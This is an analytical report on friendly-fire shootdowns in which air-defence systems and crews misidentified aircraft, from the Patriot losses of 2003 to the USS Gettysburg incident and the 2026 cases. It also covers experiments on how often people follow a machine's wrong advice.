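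Crews first used Patriot in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. The Army initially said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a congressional study found good evidence for no more than four, and the Army eventually reduced its own claim to 24. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. It cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged caution about automatic mode, but his warnings had no effect.

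In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft, since Iraq flew none during the war. But neither crew thought it was shooting at an aircraft, because the computer had labelled each plane as a missile. Restricting Patriot to missiles therefore could not protect the planes.

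### Tornado ZG710

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March, it had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They received no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and fired.

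The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot or how the Army was using it. Patriot's programmers had based the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide. This made the criteria so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

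The lack of an IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for assigning the label. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, that was therefore poor confirmation that the label was correct.

Both the Patriot battery and the Tornado had faults in identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, perhaps because it lacked a direct link to headquarters. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a check before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit warnings did not show.

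A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. The inquiry also believed that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but this is less certain, because if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The crew were also cut off from the wider air picture because they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with a better view of the surrounding traffic would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for its return, but the procedure had been written without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

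The inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it continued its approach, because its flight path would have stopped matching the criteria for its label. This is the inquiry's most important finding for a human veto, since the crew could probably have avoided the shootdown by waiting, without working out what the aircraft was.

The Army had taught the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile, because a crew that waits may lose its radar and possibly be killed. But the training had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's own weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. Petrov had doubted a five-missile attack partly because he had a definite idea of what an American attack would look like, whereas the Patriot crew had no comparable idea of an Iraqi one.

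Accounts differ on how long the crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited before firing. The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The inquiry had witness statements from both countries and the Tornado's data recorder, so its figure is probably better for the whole episode. Hawley may be counting only the last part, after the crew had finished their checks.

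Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode, but according to the inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. If so, they accepted the computer's wrong identification of the aircraft, rather than failing to stop an automatic launch.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft, concluding that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. It found that the crew had followed their rules and were not negligent, and nobody was disciplined. The British explanation is more complete. The Army should have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer, because transponders fail often enough that the coalition had procedures for flying without one, and the Defense Science Board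 found that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

### The F-16 that fired first

An anti-radiation missile did hit a Patriot battery the next day, 24 March, but it came from a US Air Force F-16. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet south of Najaf, and the pilot destroyed the radar. None of the soldiers was hurt. The Air Force said the pilot had not known the radar was American.

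Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes another F-16 pilot, who said unapologetically that Patriots had regularly been locking on to his colleagues and that there was now one fewer radar to worry about. In his last e-mail home, Nathan White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

### False missiles before the war

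Even before the invasion, Patriot crews were seeing missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an incident in Kuwait that a Texas television crew witnessed while embedded with the battalion that later shot down White. Soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

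The battalion reported the false tracks to higher command every day. Its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, but the company's trainer could not get Patriot to reproduce the tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Riggs as saying the false tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, while soldiers tried to check them with other batteries on malfunctioning mobile phones.

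A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war. An internal Army paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), acknowledges that Patriot units in different countries did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw. Pilots did not hear about them either, according to White's father.

### How a safeguard became a shot

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Crews left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track targets and select them for engagement, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

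While the launchers were on standby, Patriot would not fire if the crew did nothing, just as in semi-automatic mode. But the computer was still in automatic mode, so as soon as a launcher became ready, Patriot would fire at any track it had already selected to engage. An order to ready a launcher was therefore also, in effect, permission to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, White was flying one of two Hornets back from a mission over Baghdad. Below him, Patriot units had moved up to the Karbala Gap, a narrow point on the route to the capital, where intelligence had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected the same track and concluded that a missile was heading for it.

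According to Riggs's sources, this track was more convincing than the earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position, and several batteries appeared to be tracking it.

The tactical director, the command-centre officer who directed the batteries' fire, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the Patriot system fired within seconds. Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

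Other accounts differ on what the radars had detected and what the order was.

| Account | What the radars had detected | The order | What launched the missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | A false track caused by radar interference | Bring launchers to ready, intended as preparation | Automatic mode |
| CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy | The leading Hornet, misclassified as a ballistic missile | Switch to "operate" | Automatic mode |
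| Riggs | The Hornet, displayed as a ballistic missile | Bring launchers up to "operate" | An automated sequence |
| Central Command, in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) | The Hornet, which operators took for a missile | Launch two missiles | Not stated |

There is fairly good evidence that Patriot fired automatically after an order to make the launchers available. The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered a launch, which would leave no room for a misunderstanding, but the Post was paraphrasing a summary. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, reporting on the same summary, says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to the other three accounts.

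Only Hawley reports what the director intended, but he had read the classified inquiries and interviewed people who knew about the incident, so his version deserves some weight. If he is right, the safeguard failed because one command both prepared the weapon and released it. If the director did mean to fire, the safeguard worked as designed, but the person who took a second look made the wrong decision. Hawley later wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that standby had been a poor way to prevent automatic launches, and that the Army replaced it with a setting in which operators must explicitly consent to each shot.

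### Should the officer have stopped it?

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after the missiles had launched. Hawley thought this unfair. The board knew the target was a Hornet, which in his view made the evidence available at the time look clearer than it had been. He also doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they were shooting at an aircraft. They had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

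The reprimand may never have been issued. The head of Central Command asked for a review of the findings, and in December 2004 a spokeswoman for the command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

CNA criticises the operators more. An American early-warning aircraft had tracked both Hornets and reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns, because it had not matched its tracks to that report. CNA says that the operator who gave the order had not been monitoring the available information and had not examined the track first.

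This criticism is stronger than the board's because it concerns checks the operator could have made before the launch, not a decision to abort in the few seconds after it. But it doesn't refute Hawley's defence, since the Army had given its crews little practice in questioning a track.

### Where did the false missile come from?

The physicist Theodore Postol, a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed that its radars were interfering with each other. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he considers two similar radars tracking the same aircraft.

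If a pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly late, the first radar may process it as another echo of its own pulse. It then plots a second object in the same direction but farther away. In Postol's example the delay is 0.1 milliseconds, in which radio waves travel 30 km. The radar halves that distance to allow for the round trip, so the false object appears about 15 km beyond the aircraft.

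Because the radar is looking upwards, an object that appears farther away than the aircraft also appears higher. It appears faster too, because it must cover more distance to stay in line with the aircraft. At certain altitudes and radar spacings, its apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. The Thule radar's mistake with the Moon in 1960 was similar.

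Postol's explanation, which he called a guess, fits the circumstances well. The battalion's batteries were operating near each other, and Hawley also attributes the track to interference. He adds that one type of Patriot interceptor has its own radar seeker for the final approach. Because there was no missile, the seeker found the Hornet instead. The exact cause will probably never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

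How much the crew could have done depends on which explanation is correct. Riggs describes a control that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Patriot fired before anyone used it. If the software had mislabelled the Hornet, the speed would have exposed the error. But if the radars had produced one of Postol's false objects, the display might have shown a missile's speed, and checking it would have made the crew more confident in the wrong identification.

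Central Command found that the matching reports had made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But the batteries' agreement was weak evidence, because they used the same kind of radar and software and, on Postol's theory, were causing each other's errors. Similarly, the three American command posts that agreed in November 1979 were all displaying the same simulated attack.

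The Tornado was shot down because Patriot's classification criteria were broad and the aircraft's IFF reply was missing. Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. *Machine Failing* points out that false tracks from interference played no part in that shootdown or in the encounter with the F-16.

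### Two batteries that held their fire

At least one other crew refused to shoot that night. According to Riggs, the second Hornet also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screen of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were farther from the front.

The next day Echo, the battery that had shot down White, saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

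These stories come from unnamed Army sources, who were not right about everything. They told Riggs that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but both official investigations say it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. If the stories are broadly accurate, though, they describe the clearest successful vetoes in the Patriot record. Alpha's officers had time to look at the data and used it. Their success suggests that the flight data could expose at least some of the false missiles.

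Echo's officers had just learned how badly the system could be wrong, and they may have found 15 missiles at once too many to believe. But the same distrust would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real. Echo had no contact with headquarters and no better sensor, so it had little way of telling whether they were.

### A success with three deaths

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board counted eight as destroyed and the ninth as probably destroyed, and none caused damage or deaths.

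The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed that Patriot intercepted nine out of nine missiles, but that record covers only the missiles it fired at. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot did not fire at another six because of where they were expected to land. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* found that the Army had not fully explained why Patriot did not engage several missiles.

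Hawley counts 11 engagements in which US Patriot units fired, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. *Machine Failing* gives three incidents in 12, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 encounter, in which Patriot did not fire. Hawley's figure is therefore the better measure of how often a Patriot shot was a mistake.

The Defense Science Board pointed out that with about 60 Patriot batteries and some 41,000 coalition flights, batteries had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Patriot misidentified only a tiny share of the aircraft in the sky, but real targets were so scarce that those mistakes made up nearly a fifth of its shots.

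The board blamed the losses on the poor performance of Mode 4, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. It found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and recommended giving operators more control.

### Was anyone really supervising?

In 2004, Major General Vane of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how Patriot crews had come to trust the system so completely. Hawley answered that the problem had started years before the war. Patriot's designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it.

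Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would keep the system safe by vetoing its mistakes, but never tested whether they could.

The Army trained crews in ways that made them less likely to overrule the system. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills", and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Inexperienced soldiers also tended to fill key positions in the battery and the command centre.

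American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody had clearly defined the term and that officials could claim to meet the requirement by having someone sit at the console. He therefore believes that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

*Machine Failing* accepts much of this history but doubts that better crews would have helped much, because operators had so little time and information to overrule the system. It puts most of the blame on how the Pentagon bought the software. In 1985 Raytheon won a contract to modernise it, and followed a process that left most user feedback until the end, when fundamental changes were no longer practical. Hawley agrees that this was a serious obstacle, so the two differ mainly over how much training could have achieved.

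The Tornado shootdown supports Hawley's argument. A crew that had practised recognising false alarms might have waited, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The Hornet shootdown fits *Machine Failing* better, because the track looked credible and the crew had only seconds. However, a director who knew the system thoroughly might have remembered what readying a launcher would do.

Alpha's and Echo's refusals also show that Hawley's conclusion is too sweeping if he means it literally. Alpha and Echo belonged to the same Army and presumably had similar training, yet they rejected what their screens showed. His point holds better as a warning about what crews will do when a track looks convincing and time is short.

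### Taking away the authority to fire

Joseph Cirincione, who had led the congressional study of Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down after the first loss until it understood the cause. That would have saved White, but it would also have left troops exposed while Iraq was still firing missiles. On 20 March, Patriot had shot down a missile that Army commanders said threatened a camp with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

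After the loss of the Hornet, the Air Force required its controllers to authorise every Patriot shot. Until then, Patriot battalions had been able to launch without approval from above. The rule gave the veto to someone with a wider view of the airspace, and it reversed the default, since crews could no longer fire unless a controller approved. But permission could come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's judgement the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

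Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so no one died because of the restriction. If Iraq had launched another, the troops below might have had no defence against it.

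## Have air-defence crews done better since?

Since 2003, crews have repeated several of the earlier mistakes. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down an airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two jets belonging to the aircraft carrier it was protecting. Both crews were expecting an attack, and neither knew that a fault in its own equipment was distorting its information about nearby aircraft. Friendly forces brought down four American jets in 2026, but there is no good evidence yet that automation contributed.

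### Flight 752

After a Patriot battery shot down the Hornet in 2003, Patriot crews needed outside approval for every shot. Iran had a similar rule in 2020, but a missile operator fired without approval.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defences were on alert for a counter-attack, but the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners. About three minutes after take-off, a mobile Revolutionary Guards battery fired at the aircraft, and it fired again about half a minute later. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

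Iran's civil aviation investigators found in their final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign its radar, so every bearing on the display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the battery and flying north-west, but the operator's screen showed it to the south-west and flying towards Tehran.

The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. His rules did not allow him to fire if he could not reach the centre, but he fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. The Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had taken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

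Under that rule, a broken connection counted as a refusal, which should have saved the airliner. But the battery could physically fire without the centre's consent, so the rule worked only if the operator obeyed it.

The misalignment doesn't fully explain the mistake either. It would have rotated the airliner's position and course on the screen without changing its distance, height or speed. The operator could still have noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily at an airliner's speed. Commander Carlson of USS Sides had used the same kind of evidence in 1988 to judge that Iran Air Flight 655 was not a threat.

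In June 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government reported that it had found no evidence that anyone planned the shootdown, and thought the operator had probably acted alone. It also called Iran's official account misleading and superficial, and held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for underestimating the danger to airliners. The team had no access to the battery or its crew, so Iran is the only source for the claim that the radar was misaligned.

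### A cruiser that had barely trained with its carrier

USS Gettysburg directed air defence for a carrier strike group, made up of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the group launched its first strikes against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that had been attacking ships from Yemen. A year later, the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation of what followed the strikes.

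The cruiser's crew had little practice with the aircraft they were protecting. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. In the 45 days before the incident, Gettysburg had spent only seven with the group. Its crew took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return.

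The ship's two main electronic means of recognising friendly aircraft were identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share data, including their own positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. TWZ reports that the IFF display sometimes showed outdated information or did not match IFF replies with tracks from other sensors.

Air Force Times reported that Link 16 was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., so it was working again more than two hours before the shots. But investigators also found a fault in how the ship handled aircraft's reports of their own positions.

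The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

As the jets came back, a new shift was taking over in the cruiser's combat information center. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. A Hawkeye radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The ship's IFF had failed too, and the new shift did not know it, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

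A missing IFF reply is at least some evidence that an aircraft is not friendly when IFF is working, but almost none when it is broken. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could give a missing reply too much weight. The Tornado lost in 2003 probably had a faulty transponder, which affected only that aircraft. A fault aboard the cruiser could make every returning jet look suspicious, and several unidentified contacts in a row would look much like a Houthi salvo.

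### Two missiles in about a minute

The ship's screens showed the returning jets as "unknown". The team in the combat information center mistook them for cruise missiles, and Hodges decided to fire. Gettysburg launched two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

The first target was a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier. Its two crew members saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers pulled both from the water.

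The crew of a second Super Hornet saw the explosion and then another missile curving towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the crew considered ejecting but stayed in the jet. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out. They landed safely on the carrier.

The evidence better supports a plain miss, though some reports suggest that the ship stopped this missile. Both airmen described a miss followed by an explosion in the water, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) calls it a "near miss" without mentioning an abort. But the Associated Press writes that Gettysburg stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated". If they are right, someone aboard used the last possible veto by aborting the missile in flight. The accounts may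 be compatible, since a missile that had lost guidance from the ship might also have missed.

### Who could have intervened?

The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice something seriously wrong. At 11:25 the lawyer saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on what the group had identified as a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

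The staff's battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay reflects badly on the staff, but it probably did not cause the loss of the first jet, because the missile fired at it was in flight at about the time the alarm was raised. An order could have prevented the second launch only if it had reached the cruiser within about a minute. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so they might not have acted on an order even then.

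Investigators nevertheless thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but failed to provide "forceful backup". This is the Navy's term for pointing out a colleague's mistake, even a superior's, and persisting until someone deals with it.

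That finding is hard on the sailors if it refers only to the minute of firing, but more convincing if it covers the whole evening. People who knew that IFF was unreliable could have made sure the next shift knew, and the strike group could have told the cruiser clearly which jets were still in the air. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" indicated the jets were friendly. Task & Purpose adds that investigators thought physical and psychological factors might have impaired the watch team's understanding.

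### Why did the third jet escape?

Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, and neither Task & Purpose nor Air Force Times explains why. Task & Purpose notes that the military's first statement mentioned only the jet that was shot down.

Someone aboard may have recognised the aircraft or finally heard a call to cease fire. Or the crew may still have been preparing the shot when the mistake became obvious. The watch captain's order is a less likely explanation unless the ship targeted the third jet several minutes after the other two.

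This was the only one of the three engagements that ended before a launch. Alpha Battery's reported refusal in 2003 was a veto because its officers had examined the flight data first. The Navy hasn't explained why Gettysburg held its fire, so the third jet's escape can't yet count as a veto.

### The captain and the software

The investigation blamed Hodges most heavily, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. It also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited what he could do.

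The inquiry into USS Vincennes had been more lenient, judging Captain Rogers only on the information he had received. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges on the "totality of information" available to him and his crew. This stricter test better shows whether the ship could have caught the error, but it is a less fair way to assign personal blame because it holds a captain responsible for facts his crew may not have told him.

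Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times says he had completed a normal two-year tour and that the redacted report does not state whether the Navy fired him for cause. The Navy says it took action against everyone involved but refuses to give details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk.

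Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but it also lists the broken IFF among the causes. The repairs suggest the equipment mattered a good deal.

The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. A senior official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) would not say with full confidence that these measures covered everything that could go wrong. Details of the shootdown appeared on social media while the investigation was still secret, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

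### Did the crew trust the machine too much?

Investigators criticised Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, a criticism that recalls the Patriot shootdowns. Patriot's computer, however, had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, while Gettysburg's screens showed the contacts as "unknown". As far as the published findings show, the sailors themselves decided that the contacts were cruise missiles.

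The crew seems to have relied too heavily on the system by assuming it would show a friendly aircraft as friendly. Air Force Times quotes the investigation on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The automation bias in this case was trusting the absence of a friendly identification. To counter it, the crew would have had to ask whether the equipment was working, which is harder to remember than questioning an alarm.

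Gettysburg is therefore only partly a test of a veto over automation. Faulty equipment hid the jets' identity, but a person proposed the shot and others failed to challenge it. Redactions leave some doubt about this, because they may hide other cues Aegis gave the crew that pointed towards a missile.

### Three jets over Kuwait

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On the morning of 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six people aboard ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

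Central Command had not specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air, Air Data News points out, though many people would take "air defences" to mean missiles launched from the ground. Two days later a Wall Street Journal reporter, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*.

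The visible damage fits that account. Air Data News describes one jet with its tail fins missing and an apparent fire in the rear fuselage, which suggests that a missile hit it from behind. A fighter could easily have fired from that position, although a ground-launched missile can also hit an aircraft from the rear.

Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that three men told Iranian state television in June that they had caused the confusion by flying two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp. The men hid their faces and had an obvious reason to boast, but their claim is not far-fetched, because Central Command's first statement had mentioned Iranian aircraft. A Kuwaiti pilot looking for Iranian jets would have had more reason to mistake an American fighter for an enemy than a pilot looking only for drones.

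Official accounts have added little. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September the US Congressional Research Service was counting the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Air Data News found that neither Central Command nor Kuwait's defence ministry had publicly confirmed which weapon destroyed them.

If the reports about the F/A-18 are correct, a pilot chose the targets and fired three times, and no automated battery was involved. It was therefore premature for some commentators to cite the losses as a warning about automated air defence. The pilot may have relied on a faulty display or on bad information from a ground controller, but there is no public evidence of either. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the most important unanswered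 question is why the pilot failed to recognise the F-15Es.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after Iran launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Iranian officials said another American aircraft had hit the jet. Two days later Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

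It is not clear whether a weapon struck the F-16. The full investigation is still under way, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026).

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to the Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Parnell defined the new term as any engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units. Although the phrase could suggest a fault in a targeting system, it does not specify whether a person, a sensor or software made the mistake, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

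### What recurred and what was new

| Case | What the equipment showed | Who decided it was hostile | Who had better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, plus a misleading military IFF code | The crew | An officer in the same room; sailors on USS Sides |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The software; the crew accepted it | Possibly units with a fuller air picture |
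| Patriot and the Hornet, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The software; the crew accepted it | An early-warning aircraft |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft on the wrong bearing and course | The operator | Civil air traffic controllers |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts | The crew | The strike group's staff; the jets' own crews |

In all five cases, the friendly or civilian aircraft seemed to be heading towards something the crew had to protect. This is a lasting problem, because a jet returning to its base or carrier flies towards the defended place, as an attacker would. Crews therefore need to know when and where to expect friendly aircraft. The Tornado was following a return procedure that did not account for the Patriot batteries, and Gettysburg's watch team did not understand the plan for the jets' return.

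The crews also had recent reasons to expect an attack. Vincennes was in a gunfight, Iraq was firing missiles in 2003, and Iran was awaiting retaliation in 2020. The Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times before Gettysburg fired. An ambiguous contact is more likely to be hostile in such conditions than in peacetime, so the crews' expectations were not foolish. But they relied on those expectations instead of making checks they still could have made.

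Gettysburg's crew depended more than Vincennes's on a network that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft automatically. Such a network can prevent many mistakes, but an unnoticed fault can affect a whole group of aircraft at once. In 1988 the Iranian pilot probably never knew that a ship was threatening him. The jets' crews in 2024 knew what was happening and could tell the Navy about its mistake by radio, yet an order to stop still took almost five minutes.

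There is some evidence of improvement. More than 30 American warships saw sustained combat in roughly two years of fighting around the Red Sea, and the only known shootdown of a crewed friendly aircraft by a ship in that campaign was Gettysburg's. In 2003, American Patriots fired in 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The comparison is rough, because an attempted Houthi attack is not the same as a decision to fire, and many of the ships did not have dozens of jets returning overhead.

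Training looks less encouraging. The Vincennes disaster prompted the Navy to study teamwork under stress, but more than 30 years after the disaster, Navy investigators found Gettysburg's crew failing to correct one another's mistakes. A strike group official told them that the two-day exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

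## How often do people catch a machine's mistake in experiments?

Accident reports can't show how often crews catch a machine's mistake, because investigators seldom study cases where a crew rightly held fire. An experimenter can give many people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it. The results vary widely. Students in a 1990s flight simulation followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong instructions. In 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, adopted wrong AI advice less than a tenth of the time.

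### Following the machine and missing what it missed

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran the founding experiments with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In one that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

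The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Both groups faced the same events, so having the aid made people less watchful and more prone to these errors of omission.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions to test for errors of commission. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, or 65 percent, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

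Knowing that a machine can be wrong evidently doesn't make people check it. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Taking it away would have prevented some errors but caused a larger number of others.

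### Training, experience and a second person

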